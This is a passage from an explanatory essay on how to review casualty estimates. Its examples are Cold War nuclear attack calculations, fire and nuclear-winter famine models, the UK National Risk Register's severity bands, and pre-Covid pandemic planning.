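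The attack with 5.6 million deaths would have destroyed 42% of the silos and left about 610 missiles. Schlesinger's original attack, with 800,000 deaths, would also have left most of the missiles ready to fire. An attack that destroyed 80% of the silos would have killed 18.3 million people and still left more than 200 missiles, along with the American submarines at sea. So among the attacks on the silos alone, the ones with low death tolls would have achieved so little militarily that a Soviet leader would have had almost no reason to order them.

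Even these percentages were based on the assumption that every Soviet missile worked. They also left out "fratricide", the tendency of the first explosions in an area to destroy or deflect the warheads arriving behind them. However, a Soviet force that could place small airbursts precisely might one day have destroyed more silos with less fallout. The link between low tolls and pointless attacks therefore depended on the missiles the Pentagon had assumed, and a reviewer would need to test it again for new ones.

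The Joint Committee on Defense Production lists three other Pentagon calculations, for attacks on the silos, bomber bases and submarine bases together. Each attack would destroy about 60% of the military targets, and the estimated deaths were 3.2 million, 6.7 million and 16.3 million. The lowest estimate was for good shelter, and the highest was for very poor shelter and two surface bursts on every silo. An attack could therefore do serious military damage and kill "only" 3.2 million people, provided that most of the population was well protected. That is fewer than the 5.6 million deaths estimated for an attack on the silos alone, even though the attackers would also hit 48 bases.

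The low total for those attacks depends on shelter, part of which the Pentagon wanted to build. In his report for the 1976 budget, Schlesinger said that relocation and shelter could keep fallout deaths "well under 1 million" if people used the shelters effectively. Broyles and Wigner thought such protection was affordable. They cited a government study in which a $500 million evacuation programme cut deaths in an all-out attack from 45% of the population to 11%. Drell objected that a shelter programme on the scale planned in 1962 would have required training about one adult in five. Senator William Proxmire pointed out at the 1976 hearing that the administration had proposed cutting the civil defence budget by about a quarter.

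When a plan would change one of its own inputs, a reviewer should ask for two totals, one for the country as it is and one for the country after the programme. Schlesinger's figure of 800,000 was closer to the second total, but he used it to argue about a war that could have started that year.

### The 1986 recalculation

Congress did not pursue the subject further for a decade. Then Daugherty and colleagues at Princeton University developed what they described as the first way to calculate such casualties outside the government. They estimated that a major attack on American nuclear forces would kill 13 to 34 million people. The Pentagon's range for a similar attack had been 3.2 to 16.3 million, so the two ranges overlap only between 13 and 16.3 million.

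Part of the gap comes from the Princeton group assuming a larger attack, with almost 3,000 warheads on 1,215 targets. The targets included command posts, nuclear weapon stores and naval ports that the Pentagon had mostly left out. Some, including the White House and the Pentagon, were in or near cities.

The rest comes from assumptions about people, buildings and radiation. The Princeton group assumed that half the population had a protection factor of 3 and the other half a factor of 10. That is much worse protection than the Pentagon originally assumed, but similar to what the Pentagon assumed at the top of its range. The group also counted cancer deaths, which the Pentagon had left out.

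The Pentagon assumed that a dose of 450 rems (a unit of radiation's biological effect) would kill half the people who received it. Daugherty and colleagues used 450 as their most optimistic value and also tried 350 and 250. The 350 figure came from comparing laboratory dogs with Marshall Islanders whom an American test had accidentally exposed in 1954. A new analysis of Hiroshima survivors had suggested 220, perhaps because people who are already hurt and hungry tolerate less radiation.

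Assumptions about fire made a large difference to the estimated deaths near cities. The standard method applied the death rate at Hiroshima for a given blast pressure wherever a larger bomb would produce the same pressure. But the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT, less than a sixtieth of a megaton. The physicist Theodore Postol argued that a one-megaton explosion would start fires over such a wide area that they would merge before people could get out. For one-megaton airbursts, a model with these fires gave 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the standard one. It also gave fewer injuries, because many people the standard model counted as injured died in the fires.

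Comparing the two calculations with similar inputs is more informative than looking at the gap between their ranges, because it shows that the two groups disagreed mainly about the inputs and hardly at all about the arithmetic. For an attack on the silos alone, using the Pentagon's lethal dose and ignoring cancer, the Princeton model gave 4.9 million deaths with February winds, while the Pentagon calculated 5.6 million with March winds.

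The two totals are not fully independent, however. Daugherty and colleagues took their wind data from the Defense Department and their fallout model from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, the office that the Joint Chiefs had asked in 1949 to study bombing accuracy. If this standard model put the fallout in the wrong places, both totals could be wrong in the same direction.

They got the low end of their range, 13 million, by choosing the assumptions that gave the fewest deaths, and the high end, 34 million, by choosing those that gave the most. A reader who assumes that the likely value is somewhere in the middle is adding a claim about probability that the calculation doesn't contain. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment likewise decided that it couldn't extract a "best estimate" range from a set of government estimates.

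### Varying one input, or all of them

Changing one input at a time is the natural way to start, because it takes little effort and everyone can see what caused the result to move. But it can completely miss an effect when the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

Suppose a town of 100,000 people lies downwind of a missile field. In the planners' main case, the wind is mild and someone outdoors would receive 450 rems. Everyone is in a shelter with a protection factor of 9, so each person receives 50 rems and nobody dies. A bad wind would triple the outdoor dose, and poor shelter would mean a protection factor of 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose nobody dies at 150 rems and half die at 450.

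| Wind | Shelter | Dose outdoors (rems) | Dose in shelter (rems) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Good | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 1,350 | 150 | 0 |
| Mild | Poor | 450 | 150 | 0 |
| Bad | Poor | 1,350 | 450 | 50,000 |

If the assumptions about wind and shelter are both wrong, half the town dies. A reviewer who changes only one at a time sees no deaths and would naturally conclude that neither assumption matters.

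Analysts can measure how much of the variation each input is responsible for. If *Y* is the total and *Xᵢ* is one of the inputs, the input's share is

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

The top of the fraction is the variance of the average total as *Xᵢ* changes, with the average taken over all the other inputs. The bottom is the variance of the total when all the inputs change. If the four rows are equally likely, average deaths are zero with a mild wind and 25,000 with a bad one, and the wind's share is one third. The shelter's share is also one third. The remaining third comes from the interaction between wind and shelter.

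These shares are correct only if the four rows are equally likely. If bad winds blow on only one day in ten, the shares change, so the reviewer has to ask where the probabilities came from. When no one has a sound basis for them, it is safer to publish the table of combinations without the shares.

With five inputs and two settings for each, changing one input at a time takes six calculations, and trying every combination takes 32. With ten inputs, trying every combination takes 1,024, so analysts usually draw combinations at random instead. A few hundred draws will often show whether a dangerous combination exists. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 that changing one input at a time covers few of the possibilities. If each of ten inputs is a dimension of a box, all the combinations tested this way lie within a ball that fills about a quarter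 of 1% of the box.

Multiplying the separate effects saves effort but is unreliable. The Pentagon found a factor of four for surface bursts, three for winds and at least 1.5 for halved protection. Multiplying these gives 18, which would turn 800,000 deaths into 14.4 million. That is close to some of the later totals, but mostly by luck. The factor for winds compared March with June, whereas the estimate of 800,000 was for August. The effect of surface bursts also varied with the attack. In the July 1975 figures, bursting both three-megaton warheads at the surface instead of only one raised the deaths from 18.3 million to roughly 20 million, a change of under 10%.

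Adding up worst cases can also give a wrong total. When Daugherty and colleagues calculated each part of their hypothetical attack separately, the highest figures for the parts added up to more than the highest figure for the whole. Some people were in range of two parts of the attack, so adding the parts counted their deaths twice. The winds that carried the most fallout from the silos onto people also tended to carry the least from the other targets, so the worst cases could not all happen on the same day.

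A reviewer with little time can look for steps that two inputs both affect, as wind and shelter both affect the dose, and that have a threshold, such as the top of the river town's wall. Five centimetres of extra water or five centimetres of settling in the sandbags might do nothing alone, but if the water is already close to the top, the two together could flood 1,200 homes.

### Asking who chose the model

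A sensitivity test changes the numbers in a calculation but not the calculation itself. In 2013 Saltelli and three colleagues proposed a wider check, called sensitivity auditing, for models that governments use to justify a policy. Several of its seven rules cover ordinary good practice, such as publishing enough for others to repeat the work and finding the sensitive assumptions before a critic does. Under the others, the auditor examines who decided what the problem was, what they assumed away, and whether the modelling informs the decision or mainly makes it look better supported.

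Schlesinger's estimate does badly on these questions. The department that wanted the new options also calculated the deaths and chose which attack to model. Its total covered only one Soviet strike, although the purpose of the policy was to let the United States fire back. It left out the American reply, any Soviet response to that, and the chance that the war would grow. Changing the assumptions about wind or shelter would not have revealed these omissions, because the calculation ended after the first strike whatever the inputs were.

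Under the rules, analysts should also avoid manipulating uncertainty. An analyst can make a result look firmer than it is by giving the inputs narrow ranges, as the Pentagon did when it presented a single figure for one kind of attack. An opponent of a policy can exaggerate the uncertainty until no decision seems possible. Drell and von Hippel opposed the missiles that Schlesinger wanted, and von Hippel was also one of the three Princeton researchers, so the same scrutiny applies to them.

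Knowing who made an estimate can help a reviewer decide where to look for errors, but it can't show that the estimate is wrong. Von Hippel's group had strong motives to find fault with the Pentagon's model, yet with similar inputs they got nearly the same answer. An audit that examined only motives would have missed this agreement. The method also relies heavily on judgment, so two auditors could follow all seven rules and reach different verdicts on the same model.

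### Grading the evidence behind each number

The totals in this dispute combined numbers that looked alike in the calculation but differed greatly in quality. Analysts had measured winds for decades, but the estimated share of people who would stay in a basement for a month was little better than a guess.

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation to keep the difference visible, which they described in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. They called it NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The Pentagon's figure for the attack with two 550-kiloton warheads would have the numeral 5.6 and the unit "million deaths in the United States". The spread is how far the number could reasonably move, for example with a different month's winds. The assessment is a judgment about how far to trust the number, such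 as "probably too low".

Pedigree describes how the number came about. Experts usually score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria, which can include the evidence, the method and whether anyone has checked the result against something independent. On evidence, 4 means a large set of direct measurements, 2 means figures derived from a model or from something similar, 1 means an educated guess and 0 means speculation. A reviewer might score four of the inputs like this:

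| Input | Effect on deaths | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical winds for a given month | Three times higher in March than in June, for one attack | Weather records | 4 |
| Deaths from fire in a city | 1.5 to 4 times higher with merging fires, for one-megaton airbursts | Scaled up from one much smaller bomb | 2 |
| Height of the explosions | Up to four times higher at the surface | Reasoning about what an attacker would prefer | 1 |
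| Protection from shelter | More than 50% higher with protection halved | A guess about how millions of people would behave | 1 |

The scores are most useful when considered together with the effects. Jeroen van der Sluijs, who developed the method for environmental models, and his colleagues plotted the scores against the effects. An input with a large effect and a low score deserves the reviewer's time first, while one with a small effect can wait even if the evidence is poor. The wind has a large effect and excellent evidence, so more research on it would achieve little, and the planners should show totals for different months.

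The scores are opinions, so it helps to have several people score each input separately and to publish their disagreement, because an average of 2 could mean that everyone said 2 or that half said 4 and half said 0. Averaging the scores across inputs is the wrong way to grade the total, because three well-measured inputs can't make up for a guess that the result depends on.

Of the inputs that scored 1, the Pentagon could do little about the height of the explosions, which the Soviet Union would choose, but it could have learned more about shelter. The United States had already run some shelter-living experiments, and officials could have asked a few towns near the silos to live in shelters for two weeks and counted how many people were still inside at the end.

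## Finding the consequences a total leaves out

For decades American planners left fire out of their estimates of nuclear destruction, and no sensitivity test would have revealed the omission. Until 1982 nobody had worked out what the smoke from those fires might do to sunlight and crops. By one recent estimate, the resulting famine could kill more than ten times as many people as the explosions.

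### Why planners counted blast and not fire

In *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, Burr (2004) summarises an attack on Washington that the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden imagined. On a clear day, a 300-kiloton weapon explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. The blast crushes the Pentagon and knocks down nearby buildings, and the heat sets fire to paper, wood and office furniture over a much larger area. Within tens of minutes the fires merge into one that covers 40 to 65 square miles and kills everyone there. A planner who counts only blast damage leaves out most of the area the fire destroys.

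Eden gives more than one figure for the size of the omission. Her "very conservative estimate" is that fire doubles the damage. FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, an article from her institute at Stanford, also quotes her as writing that a firestorm would extend two to five times farther than blast damage. Those claims are very different, because a fire that reaches two to five times as far covers 4 to 25 times the area. Neither figure gives the increase in deaths, which depends on where people live and how many the blast has already killed.

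Eden, in *Whole World on Fire*, attributes the omission to the way organisations frame problems, which leads them to calculate what they already know how to calculate. American air planners had learned to predict blast damage during the Second World War, and they kept improving at it. In a letter headed *Book review on fire* in Physics Today, an analyst who had spent decades studying blast recalled that surveyors at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed by the fire damage because it made the blast damage harder to assess. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had a numerical system for rating how well different structures would withstand blast. Before a test in Nevada in March 1953, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast damage to it. This work produced better data on blast and almost none on fire, which gave later planners another reason to base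 their calculations on blast.

Some people in the government did expect fires. In 1952 RAND analysts, whose briefings reached President Truman, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion. The numbers that planners used to assign weapons didn't include this fire damage.

Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* was hostile. The reviewer, who had studied nuclear effects since 1980, thought Eden had rediscovered something specialists knew well and explained it as a conspiracy. But specialists can know about an effect that planners don't count, and Eden's explanation doesn't require a conspiracy. There is also some evidence of concealment. In 1957 John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" a study of the effects that planners ignored, and destroyed all copies.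 The study had concluded that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted everything a weapon did.

### The planners' reply

After Kistiakowsky, Burke and the secretary of defense had all objected to counting only blast damage, the planning staff in Nebraska answered in June 1961. The staff wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur" and that their spread depended on several conditions. The staff thought that Nagasaki hadn't had a firestorm. Eden and Postol dispute this, arguing that the valley at Nagasaki acted like a fireplace.

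Twenty-two years later, the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small told the Pentagon that analysts could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Their own figures partly support the planners. Daugherty and colleagues report that Brode and Small estimated the fire from a one-megaton airburst over a city could have a radius of 4 to 14 kilometres, a twelvefold difference in area. The low end applies only to extremely blast-resistant concrete buildings. For ordinary American cities, Daugherty and colleagues used 8 to 15 kilometres, which is still a more than threefold difference in area.

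Fire was hard to predict, as the planners said, but leaving it out in effect set its value to zero, which was far less plausible for a city than any figure in either range. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled further research into fire. "Fire is gravy," he said, meaning that it just made everything worse and nobody needed to measure it.

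Colley's attitude makes sense for someone whose job is to destroy targets. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a careful military planner relies on the surest means of destruction and treats anything less certain as a bonus. Leaving out fire is cautious when estimating whether a factory will be destroyed, but it makes an estimate of deaths too low. A reviewer should therefore find out what a figure was calculated for before using it as a death toll.

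### The study that admitted the omission

The 1969 study whose authors conceded that their death tolls were too low is apparently the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969). A table on page 12 gives between 100 and 120 million deaths on each side in a US-Soviet war. On page 97, the analysts warn that their later calculations count "blast effects only" and leave out secondary effects "such as fallout". They don't mention fire there, but Burr lists both mass fires and radiation among the omissions. Such warnings usually cover only the omissions their writers have thought of, so a reviewer can't assume the list is complete.

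An omission may or may not affect the conclusion. The analysts argued that neither side would gain from striking first, since each would lose around 100 million people no matter who started. Their estimate left out fire, and counting it would raise the number of deaths and strengthen the argument.

They also used the calculations to compare arms control proposals, and told readers to treat the results as approximate indicators of trends. Leaving out fire could have biased the comparison too, unless fire would increase deaths by the same proportion on both sides. But the Office of Technology Assessment later listed the vulnerability of cities to fire among the important differences between the two countries.

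### Smoke, cold and famine

Planners ignored smoke because they ignored fire. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper in the journal Ambio on how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. Earlier studies had looked mainly at dust and the ozone layer. Crutzen and Birks added the smoke from burning forests, cities and oil fields. They calculated that it could block at least half of the noon sunlight in summer over much of the Northern Hemisphere, but they didn't calculate how cold it would get.

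Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did that in the journal Science in December 1983. Some of them had previously studied dust storms on Mars. In many of the nuclear wars they simulated with several thousand megatons, land temperatures fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Government scientists were getting similar results. A 1983 study at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory found that a full-scale war could cool continental land by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive announcement reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024).

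The sceptics had good arguments. The 1983 paper in Science used a model of a single column of air, with no oceans to keep the land warm. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found much milder cooling, and judged the most apocalyptic outcomes extremely improbable, though they still thought the cooling could ruin harvests. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that such smoke might rise high enough to damage crops in South Asia, but he was wrong. Most of it stayed low and soon came down. The fires were a weak test of the theory, however, because a burning well is much smaller than a burning city.

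The dispute is now mostly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated the fire that a small nuclear weapon would start in a suburb. Very little soot rose that high, and they concluded that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 such weapons wouldn't cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, Toon and others replied that the simulated suburb contained much less fuel than a crowded South Asian city.

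### The estimate of five billion deaths

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and colleagues published the best-known famine estimate, in the journal Nature Food. They fed several amounts of soot into models of the climate, crops and fisheries, then counted the people for whom there would be no food at the end of the second year:

| Soot in the stratosphere | War assumed | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
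|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 warheads of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 warheads of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Burr's article gives this result in one line, as a projection of 5 billion deaths. But the figure applies only to the largest war, and it assumes that international trade stops. It also assumes that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive and everyone else nothing. No real government could distribute food that efficiently, so this assumption tends to make the total too low. The researchers also left out the loss of fuel and fertiliser, which would reduce harvests further. But they didn't account for farmers switching to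 hardier crops or people growing food in greenhouses or farming seaweed, and these omissions make the total too high.

The amount of soot is probably the largest uncertainty. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford research centre's announcement of a lecture by Toon, lists the steps that determine it: the likely targets, how much there is to burn, whether it catches fire, how much smoke it makes, how high the smoke rises and how much of it rain removes. If errors in four of these steps had each doubled the estimate by Xia's group, the correct figure would be a sixteenth of their 150 million tonnes, or about 9 million. That lies between the first two rows of the table, so between 255 million and 926 million people would have no food. A sceptic who accepts the Los Alamos result would reduce the soot much further, perhaps to a level at which few people starve.

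The US National Academies, one of two official bodies that have taken up the question, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025 at Congress's request. The committee followed the chain of effects from the choice of targets to the consequences for society, and found large gaps in the evidence along the way. It didn't estimate a death toll. It recommended that several research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results.

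The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, although France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The secretary-general appointed its 21 members in July 2025, and they are due to report in 2027.

For now, a defensible entry for famine deaths has to be a range, from near zero to about 5 billion, with the size of the war and the amount of soot stated beside it. If an estimate of deaths from a large nuclear war leaves out famine, it in effect counts famine deaths as near zero.

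### Effects that nobody can calculate

In a 1979 study, the Office of Technology Assessment sorted the consequences of nuclear war by how much analysts knew about them. Analysts could calculate some, such as deaths from blast and early fallout, after assuming conditions such as the wind and the time of day. Other effects, including fires, disease, and shortages of housing and medical care, were certain to happen, but nobody could calculate their size. For a third group, which included political breakup, major epidemics, and irreversible ecological damage, nobody could calculate either the size or the likelihood.

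The difference between the last two groups matters to a reviewer because a total that omits an effect certain to happen is wrong, and in a known direction. Omitting an effect that is only possible may turn out to be harmless.

In one of the study's cases, ten Soviet missiles, each with several warheads, hit American oil refineries. The analysts calculated that this would cause about 5 million early deaths and destroy 64% of the country's refining capacity. They could not calculate what would happen next to an economy with so little fuel, because economic models of the time didn't show how far industries could replace what they had lost, or at what cost. They could only describe possibilities, such as a ban on commuting by car.

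After a larger attack, the survivors would live on prewar stocks of food and goods, and would have to restore production before those ran out. The office couldn't predict whether they would succeed. It commissioned a short story about Charlottesville, Virginia, to convey what their lives might be like. Such a story can suggest effects for a reviewer to list, but its vivid detail isn't evidence of how large those effects would be.

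A reviewer should also be wary of the word "incalculable", which sometimes means only that nobody has tried the calculation yet. In 1979 the office put fire in the second group and ecological damage in the third. By the end of 1983, Brode and Small had published a method for predicting fire damage, and two groups of scientists had calculated how much the smoke would cool the land. Both sets of results were open to challenge, but they gave critics numbers to correct.

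### Listing the effects by route

To find what a total leaves out, a reviewer can list the ways in which an event could cause harm and check each against the calculation. Four routes cover most cases:

1. Direct effects, such as blast and burns.
2. Delayed effects of the same causes, such as cancer from radiation, or deaths among the injured.
3. Effects through food, health and trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices sharply and shut down water and power systems far from any explosion.
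4. Effects through other people's responses, such as retaliation, panic buying or a ban on food exports.

Past events are a better starting point for the list than the calculation itself, which contains only what its makers thought of. Anyone who asked what had destroyed Hiroshima, for example, would have listed fire. For an event without a close precedent, the reviewer can ask what each effect produces and where that goes. Fires produce smoke, which goes into the atmosphere, so the reviewer would next ask an atmospheric scientist.

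The reviewer then marks each effect as "counted" if the total includes it, "bounded" if the total omits it but someone has given at least a rough limit or range for it, and "absent" if it has no figure. The table shows these marks for an estimate from the 1979 study, in which a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets kills between 70 and 160 million Americans.

| Route | Effect | Mark | Reason |
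|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Blast | Counted | |
| Direct | Fallout in the first 30 days | Counted | |
| Direct | Fires more extensive than Hiroshima's | Absent | The standard method scales up Hiroshima's death rates by blast pressure |
| Delayed | Deaths from injuries after 30 days | Absent | The count stops at 30 days |
| Delayed | Cancer over 40 years | Bounded | Millions, few compared with the early deaths |
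| Food, health and trade | Hunger and cold the next winter | Absent | The office thought it could not estimate them |
| Food, health and trade | Crop failure caused by smoke | Absent | Nobody had studied it yet |
| Others' responses | The attacker aims at people | Bounded | 20 to 30 million more deaths |
| Others' responses | Further attacks | Absent | The analysts assumed that the war would end |

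The total includes only two of the nine effects, so 160 million is not a worst case, although a reader could easily take it for one. The total is still useful, because those two effects would kill tens of millions of people.

The reviewer can easily put upper limits on some of the missing effects. The population behind these figures was slightly over 200 million, so about 130 million people would be left if 70 million died in the first month, and fewer than 50 million if 160 million died. Hunger can't kill more Americans than survive the first month. These limits are very loose, but they show that hunger could kill more people than the attack only in the low case.

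### Counting the same people twice

A reviewer who adds an omitted effect to a total can count the same person under more than one heading. Suppose the standard blast model gives 300,000 deaths and 400,000 injuries for a city, and a model with merging fires gives 550,000 deaths and 150,000 injuries. Both total 700,000 casualties, but 250,000 people who are injured in the blast model are dead in the fire model. A reviewer who took the deaths from the fire model and the injuries from the blast model would get 950,000 casualties, counting those 250,000 people twice.

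The famine estimate can lead to a similar mistake. Xia and her colleagues calculated who would go hungry without subtracting the people the explosions would kill, so adding the 360 million direct deaths to the 5.3 billion people without food counts some people twice. At most 360 million people are counted twice, about 7% of the famine figure, so the error is small compared with the uncertainty about the soot.

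Adding up separate death tolls can count the same people twice. In its 1979 estimate of the effects of nuclear war, the Office of Technology Assessment expected tens of millions of later deaths if the immediate toll was at the low end, because the damaged economy couldn't support so many survivors. Adding 60 million later deaths to the highest immediate toll would give 220 million dead, more than the American population the calculations assumed. To avoid this, the reviewer has to take the effects in order and apply each one only to the people still alive.

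## Reporting the finding: a number, a range or a stated gap

After looking for omissions, a reviewer usually has a total that counts only some of the effects. The evidence often doesn't support the single figure that decision-makers would like, but the reviewer can report the result in several other ways.

| Form | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Good data support the inputs, and the total moves little when they change | 1,200 homes in the river town stay dry |
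| Range | The inputs are uncertain, but each has a defensible lowest and highest value | An attack kills 13 to 34 million people |
| Upper or lower bound | The evidence fixes only one side | Hunger can't kill more people than survive the attack |
| Severity band | Officials have to compare many different risks | "More than 1,000 deaths" |
| Break-even value | Nobody can estimate the impact, but the decision depends only on whether it exceeds some size | The programme is worth its cost if the disease would kill more than 5,000 people |
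| Stated gap | Nobody has a sound basis for any figure | "We have no estimate of deaths from the collapse of trade" |

A best estimate can mislead if readers don't know what kind of estimate it is. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year worldwide. Most years will probably have far fewer deaths, and a few will have far more. The average is useful for dividing a long-term health budget between pandemics and other diseases, but a hospital planner needs an estimate for the bad years.

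A bound is often enough to settle an argument without an estimate of the true figure. The heatwave planners claimed that cooling centres would prevent "the great majority" of deaths, and an upper bound of two-thirds showed that they hadn't justified this.

An auditor who states a gap should name the missing effect, explain why it has no figure, and say which way it would move the total. This statement should stay next to the number, because people copy numbers without the caveats, as happened in Britain before the Covid-19 pandemic.

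### The British register's bands

British officials use severity bands in the National Risk Register because they have to compare floods with cyber attacks and diseases. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these examples:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
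| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each band until the top one, which has no limit. An accident that killed 1,001 people would score 5 for deaths, the same as a pandemic that kills 840,000. If the bands had continued at the same rate, the pandemic would be in band 9. A minister therefore can't tell from the matrix at the front of the register when one catastrophic risk is hundreds of times deadlier than another.

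The scores also mainly cover effects within the UK. The 2025 edition rates a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK as "significant", one level below a nationwide power cut. If the miscalculation led to even the smallest war that Xia and her colleagues modelled, 255 million people might go without food, nearly all of them outside the UK.

The text behind the scores is better because anyone can repeat its calculation. *Pandemic*, the Cabinet Office's online register entry for that risk, describes a reasonable worst case in which half the population falls ill and, of those people, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. For a population of about 67 million, this gives the entry's totals of 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. Officials also state that the figures assume no successful countermeasures.

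A reasonable worst case is not an upper bound. The government's 2016 assessment of pandemic influenza, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, states that a virus could be both highly transmissible and severe, and concludes, "Pandemics significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case are therefore possible."

### 820,000 deaths or 200

Before Covid-19, officials planned separately for pandemic influenza and for other emerging infections, which they expected to cause far smaller outbreaks. The first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), gives the 2019 worst cases as 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from other new diseases. The 2016 assessment had put the second figure at 101 to 1,000.

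Officials left all countermeasures out of the influenza figure, but for the other figure they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The 4,100-fold difference therefore came partly from the diseases and partly from these assumptions. Hallett found that officials had not considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and needed contact tracing on a similar scale.

The health department based its scenario for other diseases solely on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus infection. The government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had called an event of that size "likely" and "probable", but added that "beyond that no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". In effect, the committee had stated a gap for anything larger. The department's scenario gave everyone using the assessment the impression that they needn't prepare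 for a pandemic of anything except influenza. Hallett calls the lack of a larger scenario a "fundamental error", because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a parliamentary committee on risk planning, told the House of Lords (2023) that the committee had heard a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time he spoke, there had been some 211,000. The comparison is slightly unfair if the lower figure came from the SARS scenario, which described an outbreak that officials had contained. But if it did, the committee received the figure without being told that it depended on containment.

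### The missing consequences of countermeasures

Officials said they left countermeasures out of the influenza total because their effect would depend on the virus, and they repeated this caveat in 2014, 2016 and 2019. The caveat was honest, but countermeasures were the part of the outcome that the government could influence most. Hallett found that planners treated widespread illness and death as inevitable and concentrated on coping with them, so they paid too little attention to testing, tracing and isolation, which might have reduced illness and death.

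Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, called this a failure of doctrine. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that he "half" agreed, because a government also needs a practical plan for when everything else has failed. The two positions are compatible if the assessment gives two totals, one with countermeasures and one without.

Countermeasures also do harm. Hallett found that officials had not adequately considered how the response, as well as the disease, could make an emergency worse. She also found that the government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, paid too little attention to the response's economic and social consequences. In March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. Businesses closed, children missed school and public borrowing rose sharply. Some of these effects would have been easy to estimate beforehand. An official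 could have estimated the schooling lost by multiplying the number of pupils by the weeks of closure, without knowing anything about the virus.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the Inquiry the main defence of the old method. She said it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything, and that her office didn't have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. The British system relied on identifying the capabilities the country would need and adapting them quickly as events unfolded.

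Her point about workload is fair. The UK government lists 95 risks and linked scenarios in the 2026 register, and four versions of each would make 380. But officials needn't treat every risk the same way. A second version matters most when the consequences could be very large and a different cause would require different preparations. Pandemics meet both conditions. Adapting quickly also requires something to adapt, and Britain had no tracing system it could expand to the size of the emergency.

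### What the government has changed

Earlier reviews had also criticised the method. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that people would read the reasonable worst case as a prediction. In September 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering finished the first external review of the classified assessment behind the register. It recommended using several scenarios for each risk, and said that impact and preparedness should drive decisions more than likelihood, which is hard to assess with confidence. That December Arbuthnot's committee published the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, and UK Parliament's announcement, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, called the government's risk assessment "centralised and opaque".

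Some of this advice had an effect. In 2022 officials replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic one, and according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023), the Academy's review contributed to the new register. Hallett welcomed the change but thought the work was unfinished. In July 2024 she recommended that the UK and devolved governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

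The government has moved slowly on this. In its July 2025 update, it promised a review of the method, starting late that year, to consider how to make additional scenarios more prominent (UK Government, 2025). It had also begun working with the Academy on a pilot to compare the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios. A year later, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reported that the review was still under way and that changes would follow from 2027.

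The 2026 register still uses one reasonable worst case for each risk. Pandemic planning now covers five routes of transmission, and the online entry lists a new coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection as variations. But the entry gives a death toll only for the main scenario, so a local planner still can't tell how much lower or higher the toll might be for the variations.

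### Working out a break-even value

Officials could have made better use of the committee's stated gap, without inventing a figure to fill it, by asking how many deaths a new disease would have to cause for preparing for it to be worth the money.

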